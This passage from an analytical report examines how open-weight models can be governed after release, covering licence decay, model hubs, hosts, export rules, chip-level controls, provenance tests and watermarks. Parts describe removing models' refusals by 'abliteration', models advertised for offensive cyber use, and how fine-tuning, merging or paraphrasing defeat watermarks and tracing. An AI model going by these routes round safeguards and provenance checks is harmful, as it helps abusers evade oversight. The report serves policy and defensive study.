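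Suppose instead that a developer's licence required everyone who runs its model to keep a monitor. The travel company's lawyers would probably read the licence and tell the engineers to comply. The developer couldn't tell whether they had, and the fraudster would ignore the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better documentation and licensing but accepts that these also need robust enforcement and technical means of detecting misuse.

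People can obey or enforce a licence only if they know which one applies. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can know this on Hugging Face in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression or another method. They identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of derivation.

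A program classified the licences by looking for prohibitions, named harms and known licence families such as RAIL. In a check against 200 licence texts, it was right in 96% of the cases where it reported a restriction, and it found 91% of the restrictions present.

Xu and colleagues found that visible restrictions disappeared quickly. The share of descendants that still showed them roughly followed a curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps:

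share after *h* steps ≈ 2<sup>−*h*/1.31</sup>

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Each new version inherits the weights automatically, but the licence information survives only if every publisher along the way adds it again.

They also asked a broader question, whether an outsider could work out from public records which restrictions applied. The answer was no if the model's own licence information was missing, or if gaps or conflicts further up the line made it ambiguous. The share of models for which the answer was yes is

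*D*(*h*) = 1 − missing(*h*) − ambiguous(*h*)

A model labelled "MIT" that descends from one with a binding RAIL licence still counts as a yes, because the records reveal the conflict. Xu and colleagues define the governance horizon as the first step at which *D* falls to 20% or less. This was step seven, where *D* was 9%.

The figure of seven steps is too favorable, because *D* had already dropped to 38% after one step, before recovering somewhat and falling again. With a cut-off of 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would be one step. A company that downloads a slightly modified model from a stranger may therefore be unable to tell what it has agreed to, even if it wants to comply.

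For comparison, the study followed software packages on PyPI, the main library of Python code, starting from those under a strict licence that passes its terms on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of dependent packages fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to each package's machine-readable list of dependencies. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because it compares the strictness of software licences with the visibility of rules on harmful use.

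The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers one site, Hugging Face, at one moment, and a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from the records. The study also covers only published models, so it can't show how people who fine-tune a model without publishing it treat licence terms.

Xu and colleagues simulated three repairs. Two of them copied missing licence information from a model's ancestors, and neither moved the horizon when it reached fewer than half of the models with missing information. Many of these models have no ancestor with a clear licence, so there was nothing to copy. The third repair required every model it reached to declare a licence, and treated a model as restricted if its ancestry didn't settle the matter. The horizon moved to an average of 8.5 steps when this repair reached half of the models and 19.8 when it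 reached three quarters, though single runs at three quarters ranged from 8 to more than 30. Part of that gain arises because the rule would label some models as restricted when nobody had restricted them.

More complete labels could still be inaccurate. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 supply chains across Hugging Face and GitHub, a code-sharing site. In 91,067 of them (39%), a model or other product carried a definite licence even though the licence of something it was built from was unknown. For rights holders who need others to comply, the study recommends adding a contract or controlling who can download the files. Controlling downloads would give the developer the names only of people who got the model from the official page.

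## Hosts, clouds and chips as points of control

Most operators depend on other companies. The fraudster got the weights from a website, the travel company may pay a host, and the wholesaler buys or rents its computers. If a government could make these suppliers monitor their customers or refuse to serve them, runtime governance would reach some operators who would never cooperate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, "but only at the right chokepoints".

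What a supplier could contribute depends on what it handles:

| Supplier | What it can see | What it can stop | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Which account or internet address downloads which file | Further downloads from its site | Get the file from another site or another person |
| Router, which passes requests on to many hosts | Requests, answers and the host that served them | A customer's or a host's use of the router | Go to a host directly |
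| Host | Requests and answers, unless encryption hides them | A request, a customer or a model | Rent processors or buy a machine |
| Cloud company | Who pays, which chips they rent and how hard the chips work | The rental | Buy a machine or rent in another country |
| Chip maker | Who buys, and in future perhaps where a chip is and what kind of work it does | A sale, and in future perhaps a chip's operation | Use old chips, smuggled chips or an ordinary computer |

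Only the router and the host handle the text of a request. The other three have information about the customer, which may be enough to refuse a sale but is rarely enough to recognise a phishing campaign.

### What a hub can remove

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But in July the site held more than 6,500 models tagged with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights. It grew out of a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request.

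In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader still offers another abliterated version, which people can download after accepting some conditions, and claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader also advertises a version of GLM-5.3 for offensive use and claims it has produced working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not others.

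The policy is hard to apply consistently, partly because it depends on what a model is designed for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, says the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". A rule based on what models can do would be easier to apply consistently, but it might also cover the original GLM-5.3. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.

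After a takedown, anyone with the original weights and Weidmann's tool can make the modified model again, but people without much skill will find it harder to get a copy. That made a large difference in the invented deployments discussed earlier, because careless abusers mostly kept the default monitor unless a version without it was easy to find. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly distinguishes between determined criminals being able to remove safeguards themselves and modified models being distributed to everyone.

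A hub could also keep a list of who downloaded a model before its removal. The list would include researchers and people who were just curious, and some of the names would be false. It would not show what anyone did with the model after downloading it.

### How much memory a model needs

A downloaded file is of little use without a machine that can hold it. The weights take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

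Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table compares Kimi K3 with two smaller models.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes | At least 18 H100s |
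| A model with 120 billion weights | 240 gigabytes | 60 gigabytes | One H100, or a desktop with 96 gigabytes of suitable memory |
| A model with 7 billion weights | 14 gigabytes | 3.5 gigabytes | A common laptop |

Eighteen H100s would leave only 40 gigabytes for everything else, including the text of the conversations the model is processing. Because these chips usually come in servers of eight, an operator would probably use three servers, or 24 chips. These servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so a hobbyist is unlikely to own them.

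The chip count makes the barrier look higher than it is, because a patient operator can keep the weights in cheaper, slower memory. The main limit is then how fast the machine can read them:

most tokens per second = memory speed ÷ data read per token

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion, which take up 2.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A desktop whose memory delivers 250 gigabytes a second could therefore produce up to 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. If a model the size of Kimi K3 used 50 billion weights per token, or 25 gigabytes, a business server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, reading 500 gigabytes a second, could produce up to 20 tokens a second without AI chips. Real speeds would be lower. Such a server would be a poor way to serve thousands of customers, but it might be enough for one fraudster.

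Costs are also falling, though cheaper chips are only a small part of the reason. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes cites Stanford University's *2025 AI Index*, which estimated that hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year. At that rate, a $400,000 server would still cost about $67,000 after five years. But the index found that the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the 23 months to October 2024. Cheaper hardware would have only roughly halved the price over that period. Most of the rest of the fall must have come from smaller models, better software and competition among sellers.

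Someone who needs a fixed level of ability can wait until a model that fits on a desktop provides it. Waiting may suit a writer of phishing emails, since recipients don't get much harder to fool each year. An attacker who faces defenders with the newest models may need the newest and largest ones too, and so has more reason to rent chips. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 24 of them cost $72 an hour. A criminal group can afford that, but renting them involves a cloud company.

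### What hosts see and what they keep

Using a host is usually easier than renting processors, but it isn't clear how much open-weight use goes through hosts. OpenRouter, the best-known router, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). That total includes closed models and leaves out customers who use a host directly, and nobody can count the tokens people generate on their own machines.

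A host can filter and log the requests it does receive, look for patterns across accounts and ban users, much as the developer of a closed model can. But logging gives another company a record of what its customers ask, a worry that recent events have made concrete.

Over several months in 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. As *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains, each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to try the keys, and when someone tried them, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read and which service had received it.

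At least three AI providers showed signs of leaking data. The true number may be higher, because the test could detect only people who used what they found. A thief who copied the prompts and ignored the bait would have left no trace. When someone did try a key, the test could not show whether an outsider had broken in or an employee was snooping.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company then removed three hosts from its service, notified customers who might have been affected, and withdrew "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one host's access point for one model. Zero data retention means that a host doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. OpenRouter is also checking whether some hosts pass requests on to third parties, in which case customers may not know who is running the model.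 Together AI, a larger host, disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that some prompts customers sent in June and July had leaked.

Zero data retention protects well against leaks, but it weakens monitoring. A host that stores nothing can still run a guard model on each request and block the ones it flags. It can't go back through a month of requests after a bank reports a fraud, or notice that several accounts are working on the same campaign. Anthropic made the opposite choice with its 30-day retention for Fable 5. A host could compromise by keeping only the guard model's verdicts and the text of flagged requests, so that a leak would expose much less.

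Suppliers' published rules differ in whom they protect. Hugging Face's content policy is meant to protect potential victims of an attack, and the company applies it unevenly. OpenRouter's data rules protect customers, and it enforced them within days. Bitdeer, which rents out chips and sells access to hosted models, has blocked internet addresses in countries under US arms embargoes and tightened identity checks for all customers, as EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* reports. Its purpose was to comply with export law, and a customer in an approved country with a genuine passport could pass the checks and then write phishing emails.

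The episode shows that a router has power over hosts. Miller names Phala as apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month to 11 November, and sent none after that. A router could also threaten to remove hosts that don't screen for abuse. It could check compliance with marked prompts, such as a request for help with an obvious fraud, and see whether anyone closed the account. So far, OpenRouter has announced such tests only for data handling.

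### Hosts that can't read the requests

Phala offers what Miller calls private inference, and its main selling point is that it can't read its customers' prompts. The customer's software sends each prompt, encrypted, to a protected machine, which the industry calls a trusted execution environment. The machine's hardware signs a certificate, or attestation, that identifies the code it is running. The customer's software can compare this certificate with the published source code before sending anything. If they match, and the code is sound, only the program inside the machine can read the prompt.

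If this works as intended, the host can no longer see what customers do with the model, which is what made it useful for monitoring. It still knows who pays and how much they use the service. OpenAI began testing private inference in November, so developers of closed models may also give up some of their ability to see how their models are used.

In practice, the protection has had weaknesses. The Phala server in the Dragos episode was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machine. At NEAR AI, another provider, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected environment for part of early November. The model-serving software NEAR AI used had an administrative route with no password, and a second flaw let outsiders reach it. Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August but not the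 rest of the attack chain. An attestation identifies the code, but someone still has to work out whether the code is safe.

These failures were bad for customers, but they don't help anyone monitor abuse, because thieves who exploit them are unlikely to report what they find. A more useful possibility is to put the monitor inside the protected machine. The published code could include a guard model that blocks dangerous requests, or reports only a customer's number and a category such as "malware". Customers could verify that it reports nothing else, which would answer much of the privacy objection. However, customers who didn't want to be monitored could also see that the guard model was there and go elsewhere.

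### Checking who rents the chips

A cloud company that rents out bare processors is one step further from the content. It owns the machines, so it may be able to inspect what runs on them, but customers reasonably expect it not to, and protected machines can prevent it from doing so. It can still monitor who the customer is and how much computing they use, and US policy has concentrated on those.

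In January 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded that those controls did not cover selling computing capacity over a network. It confirmed this in 2014. Data centres could therefore give customers remote access to chips that could not legally be shipped to those customers without a licence, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

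#### The 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. The rule would have implemented a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and part of an October 2023 order on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* explains that US cloud companies and their resellers would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. The aim was to establish which customers were foreign and who they were, much as banks check customers' identities before opening an account.

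A cloud company would also have had to report to the department any transaction it knew of with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by ignoring warning signs.

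The Commerce Department invited comments until 29 April 2024 but had not finalised the rule a year later. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about people who run a finished model, because its reporting requirement covered only training. A foreign fraudster who rented chips to run GLM-5.3 would have had to give a name, which could help an investigator later, but nobody would have had to report the rental. An American fraudster would have faced even less scrutiny.

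#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Customer checks returned in a chip export rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. As a condition for selling certain advanced chips to China, the rule requires the company receiving them to use "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further and issued a rule on data centres outside China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must investigate who their customers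 are and who directly or indirectly owns those customers. The rule doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. BIS now also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

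The threshold for a "significant volume" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is thus

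12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 24 chips per copy, a customer could run 31 copies of Kimi K3 and stay below the threshold. The total counts chips across "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, so a customer that rented from unconnected companies might stay below the threshold at each one.

That threshold suits the rule's main target, Chinese companies that train large models on rented American chips. It will also affect Chinese companies that serve models to many users from data centres abroad. But running one copy of a downloaded model takes a small fraction of 760 chips, and the rule doesn't apply to a fraud ring based in London or Lagos.

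The rule does establish that a government can make data centres identify their customers, and suppliers have started to respond. Bitdeer's checks are one example. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now asks smaller cloud companies for lists of their customers, and for each customer's needs, before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Its purchase of Hugging Face gives it a model hub as well as influence over clouds. If governments wanted a single company to help them connect downloads with computing power, Nvidia would be an obvious candidate, which gives its customers good reason to worry.

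#### Clouds in other countries

US rules can affect foreign clouds because those clouds need American chips, though it is uncertain how long that will last. China is the clearest exception, since it has its own clouds and increasingly its own chips. Gomes cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover about half of these regions, but customers would have plenty of alternatives if only one government enforced a rule.

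Gomes argues that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing people from auditable clouds to smuggled chips, offshore providers and private machines. There is some evidence for this. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3.

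The case shows that some buyers will go to great lengths to evade the controls. It doesn't show how many others gave up, or that smuggling cancels out the controls' effect. The argument is stronger for intrusive or slow customer checks than for light ones. A hobbyist asked for a passport might well buy a bigger computer instead, and then no one would have a record of the person or the rental.

### Rules built into the chip

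Some researchers want to build the control into the hardware, so that it applies whoever the operator is. The best-developed proposal in *The Open-Weight Paradox* is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), which James Petrie and colleagues set out in 2025. It would add a second processor to each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would measure what the chip was doing and enforce rules that an authorised party could update. That party might be the owner or a group of governments that had to agree on any update.

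Several chips could combine their measurements and certify a single statement, for example that a model's training took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the details of anyone's work. This is good for privacy but of little use for finding a fraudster, because a count of operations doesn't show whether they produced a hotel recommendation or a fake invoice.

Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of training runs above a set size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on hardware that could prove its status. Each chip would have to renew its licence periodically with a licensing authority or lose some performance. Isolated sites such as the hospital's could renew by physical delivery instead of over a network.

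The rule on registered copies is the one that bears on open weights, and it is the most difficult. Unlike the locked files discussed earlier, an ordinary open-weight model contains nothing that ties it to a particular machine. The chip would have to detect that it was running, say, Kimi K3, and block it unless someone had registered that copy. An operator could try to disguise the model by fine-tuning it or rearranging its weights. Gomes maintains that the three rules don't restrict how people deploy models, but this one plainly does, and it would have little effect otherwise.

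#### What works so far

No one has demonstrated this whole system. Researchers have built parts of it:

- TALOS, a prototype that runs on two kinds of secure processor, checks that a program follows its approved path and prevents anyone from cloning it while it moves between machines.
- Keyfort adds reliable timekeeping and secure updates to one of those processors. It interrupts a program for 10 milliseconds during an update and 0.7 seconds during a move, for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of saved state.
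- A test of DeepSeek models in a protected environment on an ordinary processor got 25.67 tokens a second from a model with 1.5 billion weights. The same test found graphics chips about 12 times faster than ordinary processors on average.

The programs in the Keyfort tests were tiny. A model with 120 billion weights takes up nearly 4 million times as much space as 16 kilobytes, although a well-designed system might not have to move the weights along with the program. In the DeepSeek test, the model reportedly ran more than twice as fast with protection as without it. Protection normally slows a model somewhat, so the two set-ups probably differed in other ways.

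Miller describes commercial services that run models on protected machines with graphics chips, so Gomes's conclusion from such results that protected environments suit only smaller models for now is already somewhat out of date. These services show that attestation can work at a useful scale, but they use it to let a willing host prove something to a customer who asks. The hardware didn't stop Phala from running a server in bypass mode. FlexHEG would have to prevent this even if the owner had the chip on a workbench and plenty of time to attack the enclosure.

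#### The chips people already have

New rules would mostly apply to new chips. Gomes accepts this and compares it to the phasing out of leaded petrol, where governments tolerated old products for years while the new standard spread. If every new AI chip from next year had the controls, and the world's total computing capacity doubled each year, the old chips would provide at most one eighth of that capacity after three years.

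That would be real progress in controlling the training of the largest models, since their developers need a large share of the newest chips. But control over running a downloaded model depends on how many old chips still exist, and after three years there could be nearly as many as today. A single old chip can run a model with 120 billion weights, and so can a desktop computer that nobody would classify as an AI chip. The fraudster could buy either second-hand and use it until it broke.

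## Observing models from outside

A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a second-hand computer doesn't need a host or cloud company. But the fraud can't make money until something leaves that computer. Emails reach a wholesaler, a payment goes to a bank account, and a modified copy of the model may appear on a model hub. People who have only these traces can still try to work out which model a file or service comes from, whether a particular model wrote a text, or whether to allow an action. These tasks need different evidence. Knowing where a model came from doesn't show how people used it, and a bank can refuse a payment without knowing whether a model was involved.

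### Ancestry from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, whereas two models trained from separate random starting points have very different weights even if they behave alike. A fine-tuned copy therefore stays recognisable from its weights even if it is renamed.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two models from their weights alone. In each layer of a language model, one matrix (a grid of weights) transforms the information passing through, and another converts it back to its original format. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two:

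M = W<sub>out</sub>W<sub>in</sub>

Training produces a similar pattern along the diagonal of M in all models of this type, related or not, so they remove it:

R = M − (t ÷ d) × I

Here t is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of them, and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score measures how closely R in one model matches R in the other, averaged over the layers. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. Someone could disguise a model from some simpler comparisons by shuffling the units inside each layer, but this changes neither the model's answers nor this score.

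The method separated related from unrelated models perfectly in tests on small models, the largest with about 30 million weights. It also correctly classified ten public models, three descended from Llama 2 and seven that only shared its design. It can't show which of two related models came from the other, and it works only when both have the same number and width of layers.

A perfect result on so few models is weaker evidence than it looks. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score beats every score from a set of *n* independently trained models. If those models are a fair sample, the chance of a false match is at most 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). With seven comparison models, that limit is 1 in 8. Lowering it to 1% would take 99 independently trained models, which few designs have.

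*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) can identify a model's parent from a fraction of its file. The tool reads about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models in about two minutes. It named the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false match in 107 comparisons, though the actual rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. It also reads the compressed files that llama.cpp uses. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original on one measure and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, so compressing a model to run on a laptop doesn't hide its origin.

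The same samples can show how much each parent model contributed to a merged model, which someone makes by averaging the parents' weights. Each number in the merged model is roughly a weighted average of the parents' numbers, so the tool can solve for the proportions. For a model whose maker had published a mix of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, although it did not certify the model as a merge.

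Neither method detects distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers, because the new model inherits no weights. Someone with the resources to retrain a model heavily may also be able to erase the evidence.

Even a sound measurement may not settle a dispute over whether one model was copied from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs typically scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat it. Their own tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with a common origin, and it includes the scores of unrelated pairs for comparison.

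### Ancestry from the answers

An investigator can't inspect the weights of a suspect model behind a chat window but can ask it questions. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) choose 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom give. They ask the suspect each question with the options in four different orders and count how many of the 160 answers match the original's. In one illustration, a descendant of the original model matched it on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched it on 10.

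Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs (about 7) would be wrongly flagged, it detected 86 of the related pairs, or 87.8%. The test assumed that nobody was trying to evade detection. Most of the questions come from one public collection, and someone who knew this could train the suspect model to answer them differently. They advise against using a match as the only basis for an accusation.

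*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a suspect model descends from a developer's training run. The test uses the order of the training data, because models memorize recent examples slightly better than early ones. If the suspect predicts examples better the later they appeared in the run, it probably descends from that run. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, so an investigator can calculate exactly how likely such a pattern would be by chance. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, that probability was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six.

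These tests could show that a company's chatbot runs on GLM-5.3 even if the company denies it. They don't work on the fraudster's computer, because outsiders can't query it. For such cases, Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its text alone. They repeated the last part of the training run several times with the data in different orders, then checked whether the text fitted the original model unusually well compared with the retrained versions. This worked with as little as a few hundred tokens, about the length of a long email. A method without retraining needed several hundred thousand. Repeating even 1% of a large model's training is expensive, so a developer might do it for a serious investigation but not to check every suspicious email.

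### Mapping the public descendants

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to reconstruct family trees, some of them many generations deep. When someone finds a flaw in a popular model, these trees show which other models may have inherited it and whom to warn. They can also show how widely people have built on a version stripped of its safeguards.

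The records have large gaps. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site list no parent, and nobody verifies the entries that exist. Tests on the weights could fill many of these gaps. At two minutes each, sampling all 2.9 million repositories would take one machine about 11 years, but a thousand machines could finish in four days. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about comparing models with one another instead of with a short list of ancestors, because comparing them with one another takes millions of comparisons and new models arrive every day.

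False positives also matter more at scale. A 1% false-positive rate may be acceptable in a dispute over two models, but a hub that tested 2 million unrelated models against one original would get 20,000 false matches. It would need a stricter threshold, or people to check the matches.

The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle to tracing models is getting distribution platforms to integrate the tracing methods. It compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. The comparison is fair for models that people upload, but platforms can't trace a model that a fraudster fine-tunes and never shares.

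### A watermark in the weights

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's source. Operators can skip a watermark that the runtime adds, so researchers have tried to build the pattern into the model's weights.

A common watermarking scheme uses a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" and slightly raises the scores of green tokens as the model generates text. The selection changes with the preceding words. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) make a quarter of the tokens green and add 2.3 to their raw scores, which makes each about ten times as likely relative to the rest. They then train a copy of the model until its ordinary predictions match the altered ones. The copy produces watermarked text in any runtime, without the key.

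To test a text, the holder of the key counts the green tokens. If a text has T tokens, g of them green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the score is

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

An ordinary text of 200 tokens would have about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A detector set to a 1% false-positive rate flags a text when z is at least 2.33, which here means at least 65 green tokens.

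Two other designs change the weights more directly. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) adds secret random noise to some of the weights, then trains the model to strengthen the resulting pattern. Its score has a known distribution for any text written without the secret, so the developer can set the false-positive rate exactly. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the last layer and tests whether the text is more likely under the altered weights than under the originals. That score has no fixed distribution for ordinary text, so the developer has to set the threshold from examples, and it may not hold for other kinds of writing. The developer also has to keep the original weights secret, so the method can't be used on models that are already public.

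### What a positive result means

A 1% false-positive rate means that the detector flags 1 in 100 texts that the model didn't write. It doesn't mean that a flagged text is 99% likely to be the model's. Suppose a website has 100,000 posts and a watermarked model wrote 1,000 of them:

| Share of the model's posts detected | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged posts that the model wrote |
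|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 980 | 990 | 50% |
| 20% | 1% | 200 | 990 | 17% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 980 | 99 | 91% |

A website could reasonably use the detector to choose which accounts to inspect more closely. Many posts from one account would provide better evidence than a single post. Deleting every flagged post would be unfair in the first two cases.

When a detector correctly flags a watermarked text, it identifies only the model. Everyone who downloads the same weights gets the same watermark, so it can't distinguish a fraudster from a travel company. A negative result proves even less, since the text may come from a person, an unmarked model or a watermarked one that someone has modified.

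### How well watermarks survive

In February 2025, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* tested the existing methods and concluded that none was truly durable. Later watermarks last longer, but ordinary fine-tuning still weakens them. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark and study | Fine-tuned on | Before | After, on other text | After, on the kind of text in the fine-tuning |
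|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp, tested by Bakshi and colleagues | General instructions | Over 99% | 100% | 70% |
| Green tokens trained into the weights, tested by Bakshi and colleagues | General instructions | 99% | 95% | 9% |
| Green tokens trained into the weights, tested by Scharff and colleagues | A language or mathematics | About 98% | 28–40% | 15–25% |

The two studies used different models, data and amounts of fine-tuning, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In both, detection fell most on the kind of text the model was fine-tuned to write. If the travel company fine-tuned a watermarked model on its customers' questions, the watermark would probably be weakest in its answers to them, even though nobody at the company meant to remove it.

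Merging is another common way to lose a watermark by accident, and people have published more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues simulate merges during training, which raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, with one merging method. Compression does less damage. OpenStamp still reached 100% detection after compression to 4 bits, although Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can make a watermark undetectable.

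Someone can also rewrite the text without changing the model. MarkTune detected 96% of one model's news texts, 85% after another program had lightly paraphrased them, and 25% after a heavier paraphrase. The fraudster could paraphrase every email automatically.

Few developers appear to use provenance techniques. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded text-model families of 2025 and several image and video generators, though they note that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

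### Indirect evidence

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also look for indirect signs of misuse. These differ in how much they establish about an open-weight model's part in an incident:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a comparable closed model | People want this kind of help, and a model of this ability can provide it | Whether anyone gets it from an open-weight model |
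| A public version modified for crime | Someone made it and others can download it | Whether anyone has used it for crime |
| A victim's incident report | What harm occurred, when, and by what route | Usually which model was involved, if any |
| Threat intelligence about a group | The group had a model or planned to use one | What the model contributed |
| A seized computer or exposed server | Which weights, requests and answers were on it | Whatever the operator deleted or kept elsewhere |

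Abuse seen on closed models is most useful as an early warning. A kind of attack that first becomes practical with a closed model may become practical some months later with an open-weight model that nobody is monitoring. The warning is less reliable for abuse that closed models refuse to assist, because the people who want that help may already be using other models.

Threat intelligence can show that a group had a model without showing what the group did with it. OpenAI's account of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, leaves open whether the group's local models wrote any of the posts.

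Incident reports have the opposite weakness. The wholesaler can report the amount it lost, the account that received the money and the emails that led to the payment, but it doesn't know what wrote the emails. An incident database that recorded only confirmed uses of open-weight models would therefore miss most of them, and one that counted every well-written fraud would include many that involved no model or a closed one. It would help if reports recorded how the victim or investigator identified the model, and if victims kept the full text. A developer with a watermark or a record of its training order could then test the emails, if there were enough of them.

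### The bank has its own hook

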